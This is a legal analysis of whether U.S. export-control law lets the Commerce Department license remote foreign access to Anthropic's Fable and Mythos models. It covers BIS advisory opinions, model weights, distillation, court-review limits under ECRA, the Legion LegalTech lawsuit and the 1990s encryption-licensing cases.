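The third opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), comes closest to Fable's situation. A company asked about online stores where customers use an application on the seller's server without downloading it, and BIS found "no export of software". The foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of a foreign user who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server and can do everything that someone with an installed copy can. The company had asked specifically about encryption software that some foreign governments could not receive without a licence, and BIS saw no basis for requiring one even when those governments used the software remotely.

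A prompt and an answer fit that description well. But BIS added in the same opinion that there "may be export of technology in this context" and did not explain what it meant. The theory about answers, discussed below, depends on what BIS left unexplained.

In the preamble to its new definitions in 2016, BIS explained that a foreigner's "theoretical or potential access" to technology or software is not a "release", because such access does not reveal anything. Even looking briefly at a piece of equipment is not necessarily a release. Some commenters wanted the regulation itself to say that only actual access counts. BIS replied that its intention was already clear and that more words would complicate the text.

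Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) notes that the three opinions are tied to their facts and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. An agency can also change its position. But all three opinions were still on BIS's *Advisory Opinions* page at the end of May 2026, two weeks before the letter. That would make it harder for the department to win deference under *Kisor*, because the official position on the agency's website conflicted with the department's reading.

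The 2009 opinion gives the government some support. Under one licence exception for powerful computers, BIS barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the exported machines "either physically or computationally", so it had regulated remote use before. However, those restrictions were conditions on equipment that had already left the United States. They could be a precedent for a model that a developer runs in a foreign data centre, because sending the weights there is an ordinary export and American technology stays subject to the EAR wherever it goes. They give little support for controlling remote use of a model that runs in Virginia and serves users in Toronto.

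### Weights and foreign employees

The government's case for export controls is strongest for the model's weights, which Rozenshtein called "the cleanest fit." If Anthropic lets a Canadian engineer in San Francisco open or copy the weights, that engineer has received the model itself. This reasoning supports the letter's restrictions on foreign employees with direct access to the weights, but not restrictions on a foreign employee in sales who types prompts as a customer does.

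Even here the employee could argue that weights look more like object code than source code, because they are long lists of numbers that a computer uses and that people cannot usefully read. If weights count as software in object code form, the deemed-export rule does not cover them, and only sending them abroad would be an export. The government would answer that weights are technology, and the regulatory definition of technology does include the word "models". Mayer Brown found that the word had been there since at least 1996, when nobody drafting export rules had systems like Fable in mind.

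Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could deny access to some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness that had worried the government. It would also not affect the Toronto programmer's access.

### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein also suggests that dangerous answers are themselves technology. If Fable explains how to build a tool for breaking into networks, the explanation may be "information necessary" to develop something the EAR already cover. This argument helps the government because it doesn't require stretching the word "release" or "transmission". The user receives the answer, and if the user is in Toronto, the answer has left the country. This argument would also give some meaning to BIS's unexplained remark in 2014.

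A model's answer must still qualify as technology, which BIS has interpreted narrowly for items on the control list. Jacobson and Burton's *BIS Issues Advisory Opinion Confirming that the EAR's General Technology Note Applies* describes a March 2014 opinion under which a technology entry on the list covers only "required" information, meaning information peculiarly responsible for giving an item its controlled performance or function. A lesson on common programming errors might help somebody write a controlled hacking tool without meeting that test, while a working method for taking over a particular system comes closer to meeting it.

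The military-intelligence clause applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on the list, so the narrow test does not rule out the theory. The department could try to use the clause for information about unlisted items too, but it would still have to say what the information was for. Mayer Brown pointed out that the letter did not identify any items that the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

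It is also unclear who exports an answer. In 2009 BIS decided that when customers create data on rented computers and send it abroad, they get the main benefit, so the cloud company is not the exporter. By the same logic, the exporter might be the Toronto programmer, who requested and received the answer. But Anthropic differs from a cloud company that cannot see what its customers are doing, because it built the model that writes the answers and trains filters to block some of them. A court could reasonably treat the developer as the exporter.

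The theory's main weakness is that it does not match the department's letter, which required a licence for "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" without mentioning their answers. Harvard Law Review added that a future answer does not exist yet, so a ban on access because a user might obtain one may be a ban on potential access, which BIS had said was not a release. Under *Chenery*, government lawyers also could not count on raising the theory for the first time in court.

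A control on a model's answers could be much stronger. For example, the department might require a licence before a developer supplies foreign users with working attack code for certain kinds of systems. To justify blocking every answer, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate attack code from the bank's patch.

### Copying a model through its answers

A third theory relies on distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and training another model on its answers. The second model can gain much of the original's ability, even though the copier never sees the original's weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, extract abilities from its models this way. Harvard Law Review expected the department to argue that giving people access to a model amounts to releasing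 it if that access lets them copy it.

The review's reply is an analogy to object code. A skilled person can sometimes reconstruct something like the source code from object code with a lot of effort, yet BIS has kept object code out of the deemed-export rule. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make handing over object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one, since access gives the user less than object code does.

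In its 2016 discussion of stolen passwords, BIS explained that when somebody hacks into a database of controlled technology, the hacker causes the release. The company that stored the data shares responsibility only if it conspired with the hacker or knew what would happen. By the same reasoning, even if distillation did release a model, the distiller would usually be responsible. The developer would be much more exposed if it kept serving an account it knew was harvesting answers for a foreign laboratory. This could justify rules about bulk extraction and suspicious accounts, but a programmer who asks about one flaw takes nothing that resembles a copy of Fable.

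A provision on software keys, which BIS added in December 2024, comes closest to controlling use itself. It requires the same authorisation for providing a key that lets someone use software as for exporting the software. The department could argue that a password or API key is such a key, and that once the letter required a licence to export Fable, Anthropic needed one to give a foreigner a login. The provision's wording supports that argument better than the definition of "release" does. But the provision also covers what happens after the "initial export" of the software and its key, which suggests that BIS was thinking of keys for copies that customers already have. The provision would also be an odd way to overturn the 2014 opinion, since almost every online application requires a login and BIS left that opinion on its website.

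BIS has a clearer rule for certain encryption software, under which making the software available online to people abroad is an export unless the provider takes precautions. BIS has no equivalent rule for AI models, and even the encryption rule concerns software that people can download.

If using a model over the internet is not an export, a requirement to license exports never prohibited it, and Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving foreign customers after 12 June. But it would have risked criminal penalties if that reading was wrong, and the department plainly meant the letter to stop access.

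### The bill on remote access

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026. The bill would let BIS control remote access by foreigners to items subject to the EAR, and critics of the letter have cited it as a sign that BIS did not yet have that power. Mayer Brown reasoned that the bill reflects a judgment that BIS needs additional authority. Latham & Watkins quote Dave McCormick, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, as saying that people can train AI models on American chips remotely and that BIS "has no authority to require a license".

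The bill's drafting gives some support to the reading that "export" does not already cover remote access. Hamamoto (2026) shows that the bill leaves the definition of "export" unchanged and adds "remote access" as a separate category, which would be largely redundant if exporting already included it.

Courts nevertheless give unenacted bills little weight, with good reason. Members of Congress may vote for a bill because they think a power is missing, want to put an existing power beyond dispute, or want to add conditions to it. In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court declined to draw conclusions from a proposal Congress had not adopted, partly because the inaction could mean that existing law already did what the proposal offered. The House that voted in 2026 is also not part of the Congress that passed ECRA in 2018, and one chamber cannot change or authoritatively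 interpret the statute alone. In addition, McCormick was talking about renting chips, and a developer that serves its own model and writes the program that produces each answer does more than rent out hardware.

BIS's own conduct is better evidence. Hamamoto quotes an exchange from October 2023, when a commenter asked the agency to clarify its cloud opinions because Chinese companies could get around the chip controls by renting computing. BIS replied that it shared the concern and "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response", but it did not say that the opinions no longer applied. Hamamoto takes this as an admission that the existing rules did not cover remote use. That seems right, although "regulatory response" also suggests that BIS thought it might fix the problem by changing its regulations, without waiting for Congress. BIS was not claiming in 2023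 that its existing rules already covered remote use.

### Published technology and open weights

The EAR do not apply to unclassified technology or software that is "published", meaning available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Books and freely accessible websites qualify, and so do subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy the information. Since anybody could pay to use Fable 5, Harvard Law Review described the exclusion as "a plausible out" for Anthropic.

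It is hard to argue that Anthropic published Fable's technology by selling subscriptions, because wide use of a product does not publish the technology inside it. Magazine subscribers receive the magazine itself and can pass on its contents, but Fable subscribers receive only answers. Anthropic keeps the model secret and gives nobody a copy. The argument is even weaker for Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

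The exclusion is more useful as a reply to the government's theories. If the department argues that every conversation reveals the model, then by that reasoning Anthropic had already revealed Fable to anyone in the world with a subscription before the letter arrived, which starts to look like publication. Anthropic would still have to show that users were free to share what they had learned. When an answer only repeats information from public manuals or research papers, that information is outside the EAR no matter who asks for it.

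Developers of open-weight models, by contrast, post the weights online for anyone to download. When a person in Toronto downloads them from an American server, the model leaves the country and the recipient can run it without the developer's help, so calling this an export doesn't depend on arguments about releases, keys or distillation. But posting on a public website is one of the listed ways to publish, so weights that anyone may download and share fall outside the EAR. A developer that limits who may pass them on would have a weaker claim to this exclusion.

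BIS confirmed the exclusion despite objections. In 2016 one commenter called publication by internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the posting brief, and another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS regulations make exceptions to the exclusion for some encryption software and for computer files that can be used to make guns, but in June 2026 they made none for model weights.

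The military-intelligence clause applies only to items subject to the EAR, so it gave the department no power over weights a developer had already published. A letter sent before publication would have a stronger basis in export law, because unpublished weights are still subject to the EAR. But a ban on posting them would raise the free-speech questions that courts first faced over encryption code.

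## Who can challenge an informed letter in court, and on what grounds?

The company that receives an informed letter can challenge it in court, and a customer that loses a service because of the letter probably can too. But ECRA bars the usual lawsuit against a federal agency. A challenger has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside its powers, or wait for the government to seek a penalty and then defend itself. Courts rarely accept that an agency acted wholly outside its powers, so the June letter might have survived a lawsuit even if its legal basis was wrong.

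### What section 4821 takes away

A company that thinks an agency has misread a statute or acted without evidence normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The APA gives anyone harmed by an agency's action a right to judicial review (5 U.S.C. § 702). It requires the court to set aside an action that is unlawful, or that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", meaning that the agency did not reasonably explain it (§ 706).

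ECRA removes both rights. Under section 4821(a) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, "the functions exercised under this subchapter shall not be subject to" most of the APA. The excluded parts are section 551, which contains definitions; section 553, which requires agencies to take public comments on new rules; sections 554 to 559, which mainly govern hearings and licensing; and sections 701 to 706, which govern review by the courts. ECRA makes exceptions for civil penalties and for the separate law on foreign boycotts, but an informed letter falls under neither.

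Section 552 is not on the list, so it still applies. It requires agencies to publish their generally applicable rules and policies, and an agency can't hold an unpublished one against a person who had no actual notice of it. It also contains the Freedom of Information Act, under which people can request government records. Neither part would have helped Anthropic much, because the June letter was addressed only to Anthropic, which had read it. Section 552 would matter more if the department were applying an unpublished policy to every frontier developer.

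Exporters had better access to the courts for most of the 2000s and 2010s. The 1979 export statute contained a similar bar on judicial review, but the statute lapsed in 2001 and presidents continued the controls under IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute. The D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, pointed out that IEEPA does not mention judicial review and that the APA allows review unless another law rules it out. ECRA restored the bar in 2018.

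A company that receives an informed letter can't get the kind of court review that WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company, got in an August 2026 case. The Defense Department had put WuXi on a list of Chinese military companies under a different statute, so WuXi could use the APA. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), Chief Judge James Boasberg examined the department's three reasons, found all of them factually deficient and blocked enforcement of the designation while the case continued.

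### Claims that an agency acted outside its powers

Courts reviewed official action long before Congress passed the APA in 1946, and part of that older practice survives. A judge can still stop an official who acts wholly outside the powers Congress gave. Lawyers call a challenge on this ground an ultra vires claim (Latin for "beyond the powers").

The leading case is *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958). Federal law barred the National Labor Relations Board from putting professional employees in a bargaining unit with other workers unless most of the professionals voted for it. The board combined them without a vote. No statute let the professionals appeal, but the Supreme Court held that a district court could overturn the board's decision.

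At least one exporter has won in a similar way. In *Dart v. United States* (1988), the law let the Commerce Department affirm, modify or vacate an administrative judge's decision. An assistant secretary instead reversed a decision that had favoured the exporter, and the D.C. Circuit ruled that he had no power to do that. In both cases the agency did something the statute's text plainly did not allow.

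FedEx could not cite any such text. The company carries about 15 million packages a day. In 2017, BIS accused it of 53 violations for shipping aircraft parts and equipment to restricted buyers in France and Pakistan. Its screening software had flagged only recipients whose names exactly matched the government's list. FedEx settled for $500,000, having paid $370,000 in an earlier case. It then sued, arguing that ECRA does not let the Commerce Department punish a carrier that unknowingly helped with a violation.

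Under the D.C. Circuit's decision in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), a challenger must show that Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review, that there is no other way to get the claim before a court, and that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". The government conceded the first two conditions. FedEx lost on the third because ECRA's civil penalty provisions don't mention a violator's state of mind.

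FedEx had also argued for a less demanding test because Congress had removed only APA review, not every kind of review. The court refused, quoting an earlier case: "Garden-variety errors of law or fact are not enough." It added that judges owe the government extra deference when a statute concerns national security and foreign policy.

Eleven days later, the same court, the D.C. Circuit, applied this test in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). Changji, a Chinese textile company, runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang. In 2020 the Commerce Department accused it of using forced labour and put it on the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally may not receive American exports. Changji denied the accusation and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would suspend the listing while the case continued.

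Changji reasonably read ECRA as not allowing the Secretary to list companies for human-rights abuses. The statute tells the Secretary to keep a list of foreign persons who pose a threat under a paragraph that covers weapons, terrorism, hostile military programmes and attacks on infrastructure. Human rights appear in a different paragraph.

The court did not have to decide whether that was the best reading. It found that ECRA requires the Secretary to list the threats in the first paragraph but doesn't forbid listing others. A residual clause also lets the Secretary take "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the statute, unless prohibited by law. Changji relied on rules of interpretation, such as the principle that mentioning one thing implies excluding others. The court answered that such rules can settle close cases but can't turn silence into a clear prohibition.

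A judge can therefore think the department has misread ECRA and still have to leave its decision in place. In an ordinary case after *Loper Bright*, the agency loses if its reading is not the best one, but in an ultra vires case it loses only if its error is obvious and breaks an express limit. Because *Loper Bright* has made ordinary review tougher on agencies, exporters lose more by being barred from APA review than they did when Changji sued.

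The Supreme Court confirmed the narrow test a year after *Loper Bright*. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*, the state and Fasken, a landowning business, challenged a licence for a private company to store spent nuclear fuel away from the reactors that produced it. A lower court cancelled the licence, holding that the commission had no power to grant it. The Supreme Court (2025) reversed by six votes to three. Neither challenger had been a party to the licensing proceeding, as the law on appeals required, and the Court would not let them get around that rule with an ultra vires claim, which it saw as an attempt to "dress up a typical statutory-authority argument". They also had another route to court, by appealing the refusal to let them join the proceeding. Farah (2025) reports in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* that at least two legal experts thought the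 ruling might limit ultra vires claims more generally.

A lawyer might try to avoid the test by arguing that an unlawful letter is not a function "exercised under" ECRA, so section 4821 does not apply. FedEx made this argument in one sentence of a footnote, which the D.C. Circuit held was too little to preserve it. The court also thought the argument only repackaged the ultra vires claim. A later challenger could still argue the point more fully, but if every allegedly unlawful action fell outside section 4821, the section would bar very little.

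### Defending against a penalty

A company could instead disregard the letter and challenge it as a defendant if the government brings a case. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Ognian Bozarov* (1992) describes the limits of that defence. Bozarov, a Bulgarian trade official, arranged through a Dutch company to buy American equipment for making computer discs. The equipment needed a licence, although he alleged that his partners had told him it did not. Prosecutors charged him in 1983, apparently without notifying him. More than seven years later, he was arrested when he flew to San Francisco to host a trade delegation.

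The trial judge dismissed the charges, reasoning that Congress could not give the Commerce Secretary power to decide which exports were illegal and also bar the courts from reviewing those decisions. The Ninth Circuit reversed, partly because the 1979 statute still allowed some judicial review. Courts could hear plausible constitutional claims, such as a complaint that the Secretary refused every application from a minority group. They could also hear claims that he had exceeded his powers, for instance by controlling exports for a purpose the statute did not mention.

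But Bozarov could not argue that the equipment did not belong on the control list. Under earlier Ninth Circuit decisions, whether an item belongs on the list is not part of the crime, so a defendant has no right to a court ruling on it. In one of those cases, *United States v. Spawr Optical Research, Inc.*, Judge Pregerson agreed that courts could not review the Secretary's decision to list an item. He dissented because he thought the jury should decide whether an item was on the list, while the majority treated the Secretary's word on that as conclusive too.

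A company that receives an informed letter could argue that these decisions don't fit its case. The Ninth Circuit reasoned in part that a decision to control a commodity "does not involve the defendant's individual rights". That is true of a published list that applies to everyone, but much less true of a letter addressed to the defendant. The Supreme Court has required some meaningful review when an administrative decision about a particular person later plays a critical role in convicting that person.

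The defendant could also contest the charge without challenging the letter. Prosecutors would have to prove that an export, re-export or transfer took place, and remote use of a model may be none of these. The judge at a criminal trial would have to decide what "export" means, whereas a challenger in an ultra vires suit has to show that the department's interpretation is obviously wrong. Prosecutors would also have to prove that the company broke the law wilfully.

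Few companies would take the risk, especially because the department does not have to prove intent in a civil case. It can impose a civil penalty only after notice and a hearing, but many cases never reach a hearing. In both of its settlements, FedEx gave up its right to have a court review the agreement.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech sued over the June letter; Anthropic did not. Legion makes software that helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, and it used Fable 5 to build and run its product. It filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* (No. 1:26-cv-02225) in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June 2026. Most reports place the company in San Jose, California, although Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) calls it Canadian. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada.

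According to MLex, Legion alleged that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, and it relied on the APA, ECRA and IEEPA. Its argument about informational materials is in paragraphs 80 to 84 of the complaint, which Harvard Law Review cites. Legion asked the court to vacate (cancel) the directive and said it would also seek a preliminary injunction.

In a filing quoted in The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion told the court that it had "lost the latest tool at the centre of its development instantaneously". It argued that AI was advancing so fast that it could not later regain ground lost to competitors. When asked about the suit, Anthropic said it was "grateful to the administration for their ongoing partnership" in resolving the matter, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos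 5 shutdown* (2026).

The government could have objected that Legion was the wrong plaintiff. To have standing, meaning the right to bring a case in federal court, a plaintiff needs a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling would probably repair. Standing is harder to show when the government has regulated somebody else, as the Supreme Court noted in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). The letter bound Anthropic, which chose to comply by switching off Fable 5 for everyone. The government could have argued that Anthropic, not the department, had cut off Legion's American staff.

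Legion had a good answer, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality and a complete shutdown was therefore a predictable result of the letter. In *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025), the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the EPA's approval of California rules that bound only carmakers, because cancelling the rules would probably increase fuel sales. A customer that has lost a product it was paying for has at least as direct an injury. Legion could also show that a ruling in its favor would help, because Anthropic wanted to serve its customers and restored Fable 5 the day after the department withdrew the controls.

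The link is closer still for the Canadian developers, because the letter itself required a licence before they could use the model. TechSpot reported that they remained cut off after Anthropic restored Fable 5 with nationality checks. That conflicts with The Next Web, which described both models as offline when Legion sued, and with Anthropic, which says Fable returned on 1 July.

Nobody appears to have reported a ruling, settlement or dismissal in the lawsuit since the department lifted the controls on 30 June. By 1 July, Legion had regained what it sued for, so the court would at least have had to consider whether there was still a dispute to decide.

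### Whether withdrawing a letter ends the case

The Constitution limits federal courts to live disputes. If the government withdraws an order while a challenge is pending, the court normally dismisses the challenge as moot. Changes in government policy have ended important cases this way, including the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's long challenge to encryption licensing. A plaintiff who claims money can often keep a case alive, but an ultra vires claim can lead only to an order against the government, not money.

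The exception most useful to Legion is voluntary cessation. A defendant cannot end a lawsuit by stopping the challenged conduct while remaining free to resume it. It must show that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur, which the Supreme Court has called a formidable burden.

*FBI v. Fikre* (2024) applied that rule to a national security decision. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen, sued because the government had put him on the No Fly List. The government took him off the list while the case was pending, and an official later declared that it would not put him back on "based on the currently available information". The government argued that the case was moot, but all nine justices disagreed because the declaration did not rule out relisting Fikre if he did the same things again. The Court also held that government defendants must meet the same standard as private ones.

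The department has promised less than the FBI did. It has not publicly said that the June letter was a mistake or that it will not send another. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick left open the possibility of adjusting the requirements, and Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau could restrict models outside the voluntary process. Those statements make it hard for government lawyers to argue that another letter is unlikely.

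The government's best reply is that the facts have changed. According to the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic built a new filter in addition to its other commitments, and the Commerce Department's own AI laboratory tested the filter. If the letter responded to a particular weakness that Anthropic has since fixed, the same events may not happen again. The government could add that it withdrew the letter because of talks that began eight days before Legion sued, not to escape a ruling. It would also argue that Legion itself must expect to be harmed again, and that a letter to another developer might not affect Legion. But Legion builds its product on Anthropic's newest models, so a restriction on the next one could put it in the same position.

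Courts also make an exception for disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must end too soon for courts to review it fully, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court found two years too short for full review, so 18 days is easily short enough. However, the June letter had no end date, and the government could argue that informed letters are not inherently short, since those restricting chip sales can last much longer. A series of brief restrictions on AI models would weaken that argument.

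Based on the public record, the voluntary cessation doctrine gives Legion a real chance of avoiding dismissal for mootness. But a judge who prefers to avoid a difficult national security question could reasonably rely on Anthropic's new commitments and dismiss the case.

### Taking the June letter through the courts

If Lutnick had never withdrawn the letter, and Anthropic and Legion had both asked the court in Washington to block it, the case would not be moot. Standing would be easy to establish, because the letter named Anthropic and only one plaintiff needs standing when several ask for the same order.

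The judge would probably dismiss the APA claims at once because of section 4821. The claim that the letter exceeded IEEPA would also be weak, since Lutnick did not rely on that statute. Government lawyers would have good reason not to invoke it later, because APA review is available for action under IEEPA. Anthropic would be left with the ultra vires claim and any constitutional claims. The government might argue that Anthropic should apply for a licence before suing, but the letter had already stopped the exports, and section 4821 would also bar APA review of a licence refusal.

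The case would then become much harder for Anthropic. Its most natural argument would be that section 4817(b)(1) allows interim controls only on technology that the agencies have "identified", and that they had identified none. That might well win in an ordinary case. In an ultra vires case, the government would answer with much the same reasoning that defeated Changji: the section grants a power and does not forbid anything, and other parts of ECRA let the Secretary inform individual companies and take any other necessary action.

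Anthropic's best reply would be that Lutnick cited neither of those other powers. In its FedEx opinion, the D.C. Circuit acknowledged an earlier decision holding that an agency must defend itself on the reasons it gave at the time, even in an ultra vires case. But in Changji's case the court relied on the residual clause without discussing that rule, so it is hard to predict which approach a judge would follow.

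The argument about "specific exports" in section 744.22(b) would face a different obstacle because that section is a regulation. In Changji's case, the D.C. Circuit doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an ultra vires claim. Courts allow such claims because Congress presumably wants courts to enforce the limits it sets, and an agency's own rules are not limits set by Congress.

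Evidence about the models would hardly matter, even if Anthropic showed that rival models found the same software flaws and the security experts testified that the danger was exaggerated. Changji similarly complained that the department had not given "specific and articulable facts" for accusing it of forced labour. The court replied that ultra vires review gives judges "no occasion to flyspeck" an agency's findings.

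The objection that remote use is not an export would also be weaker than it sounds. On its face, the letter required a licence for exports, which ECRA allows the department to do. A judge could uphold the letter and leave the meaning of "export" for a penalty case. The pending bill on remote access would not help Anthropic much either. Changji cited a bill that would have added human-rights abuses to the paragraph on threats, and the court held that an unenacted bill could not create a clear legal command.

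Legion's point about informational materials fits the ultra vires test better than any of these, because section 4817(b)(4) prohibits the government from using the emerging-technology power to regulate such materials. But no court has settled whether an AI model or its answers are informational materials, so any violation would not be a clear one. Even if Legion won this point completely, the military-intelligence clause would remain in place.

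Anthropic could have sued in San Francisco instead, where the Ninth Circuit's law applies. *Bozarov* allows claims that the Secretary exceeded his delegated authority and does not add the D.C. Circuit's demanding wording. But the Supreme Court's test in the nuclear-waste case binds every federal court, so suing there would probably not have changed the result.

To win a preliminary injunction, the companies would have to show that they were likely to succeed, that they would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness and the public interest favoured them. They had good evidence of harm, especially because they could not recover their losses from the government. The judge would still probably refuse, because the statutory claims were unlikely to succeed. Free speech and retaliation claims would have a better chance, because they do not have to pass the ultra vires test.

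Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security, though not always. Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* reports that in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a divided panel of the same appeals court found that security concerns justified excluding Claude from the military's supply chain.

If the companies had won, the scope of the order would have depended on which of them had sued. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an injunction should generally go no further than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. It left open whether courts can cancel an agency's action for everyone under the APA, but section 4821 makes that power unavailable here. An order won by Legion alone might only have let Anthropic serve Legion, while one won by Anthropic would have lifted the whole restriction, because Anthropic was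 the only company the letter bound.

The government could then ask a higher court to suspend the order during an appeal. It could also issue a new letter with better reasons. After the Supreme Court rejected the Securities and Exchange Commission's reasons in *Chenery* in 1943, the commission made the same decision again with new reasons, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

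## What did the cryptography cases decide about licensing software?

ECRA bars APA review but not constitutional claims, so a developer could still argue in court that an informed letter violated its freedom of speech. The closest precedents are three 1990s lawsuits over encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. The plaintiffs objected to needing an export licence before they could share computer code. In two of the cases, the main claim was that licensing was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking or publishing.

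The government itself relaxed the encryption controls in January 2000, while all three cases were pending, although many accounts credit the courts with striking them down. A district judge ruled against the controls twice, and an appeals panel agreed with her, but the panel's opinion has no legal force today. The one appellate holding that survives is the narrower one that the First Amendment protects source code and that courts must weigh that protection against the government's reasons for restricting it.

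### From the munitions list to the Commerce Department

Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed exports of encryption software under the same rules as weapons. The Arms Export Control Act lets the President put "defense articles", such as tanks and body armour, on the United States Munitions List, and nobody may export a listed item without a licence. The list included software that could keep information secret, and anyone unsure whether it covered a particular program could ask the department for a ruling.

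President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption to the Commerce Department in November 1996, and Commerce's Bureau of Export Administration, now BIS, issued new rules under the EAR on 30 December. Clinton wrote that officials must control the software because of its "functional capacity" rather than its value as information, a passage that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (1997) later quoted.

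The new rules applied the EAR to encryption software even when it was already public, though other public software was exempt. They also widened the definition of "export" to include posting encryption code on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. Printed code stayed exempt, so a programmer could send a book of source code to Paris without a licence but needed one to post the same code online without those precautions.

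To get that licence, the programmer applied to the bureau, which consulted other agencies and asked whether the export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The government had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. The bureau promised to decide appeals "within a reasonable time", and the courts could not review the result.

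The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) replaced the licence requirement with a notice requirement for most public source code. The author had to send the bureau either the web address or a copy of the code by the time it was first posted. Officials did not review the code before posting, and people who later used it did not have to notify anyone. In 2021 the bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also dropped the notice requirement for public code that uses standard cryptography.

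### Karn and the floppy disk

Philip Karn, a network engineer, set out to test whether the State Department treated printed code differently from code on disk. In February 1994 he asked the department about *Applied Cryptography*, a book by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code for several encryption methods. The department replied within three weeks that it did not control the book. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code. The department classified the disk as a defense article and rejected two internal appeals, the second in June 1995.

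Karn sued in Washington and lost on every claim. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, Judge Charles Richey (1996) first considered Karn's argument that it was arbitrary to control the disk and not the book. The arms export statute bars courts from reviewing the "designation" of defense articles. Karn argued that the bar covered only the writing of the list, so a court could still decide whether his disk was on it. Richey called that reading strained and thought it would let every disappointed exporter sue. He also relied on a similar bar in ECRA's predecessor, the statute behind the EAR. The government could use the same reasoning against a developer that asked a court whether its model was a controlled item.

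Both sides agreed that the bar did not cover constitutional claims. Richey assumed that the First Amendment protected the code and applied the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. Under that test, the government may restrict expression for reasons unrelated to its message if the restriction serves an important interest and goes no further than necessary. Officials wanted to stop foreign intelligence targets from hiding their communications, and Richey accepted that this reason was unrelated to any idea in the code.

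Karn replied that the code was already available abroad and that the National Security Agency could break some of it anyway. Richey would not consider whether Karn was right, because he saw the argument as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, which courts should not second-guess. He also rejected Karn's due process claim, because he thought it rational to treat the disk differently from the book when typing out the book's code took more time and effort.

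In *Karn v. US Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the district court after the Commerce Department took over the controls, without reaching the constitutional questions. Because the new rules rested on IEEPA, the district court had to consider whether Karn could now bring his APA claim. Commerce then classified the disk as controlled too. James Lewis, who ran its Office of Strategic Trade, cited Richey's ruling to support the new rules' constitutionality. Karn explained in *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000) that he let the court dismiss the suit as moot after the January 2000 changes because "for all practical purposes I got everything I wanted".

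### Bernstein and the withdrawn opinion

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley when he wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He had noticed that the rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is hard to reverse. With Snuffle, he showed how to build encryption from a hash function, partly to make the distinction look absurd.

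In June 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he could publish the source code in an internet discussion group. The department told him he would need a licence, and at first its answer seemed to cover his academic paper as well. It did not make clear that the paper did not need one until June 1995, after he had sued.

In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in Bernstein's lawsuit that source code is speech. She found "no meaningful difference" between computer language and "German or French" (quoted in Brockmeier, 2003, *Bernstein wins, sort of*). That December, she held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. Clinton had already ordered the licensing transferred to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the new rules, and Patel held those unconstitutional in August 1997.

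The government had conceded at the hearing that a skilled reader could turn printed code into a working program. Patel therefore concluded that the print exemption let the code reach the capable foreigners who posed the greater threat and stopped only "the more inept". She also held that officials could not justify a prior restraint just by invoking national security. But because the questions were new, she limited her order to protecting Bernstein and people who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. She then suspended the order while the government appealed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

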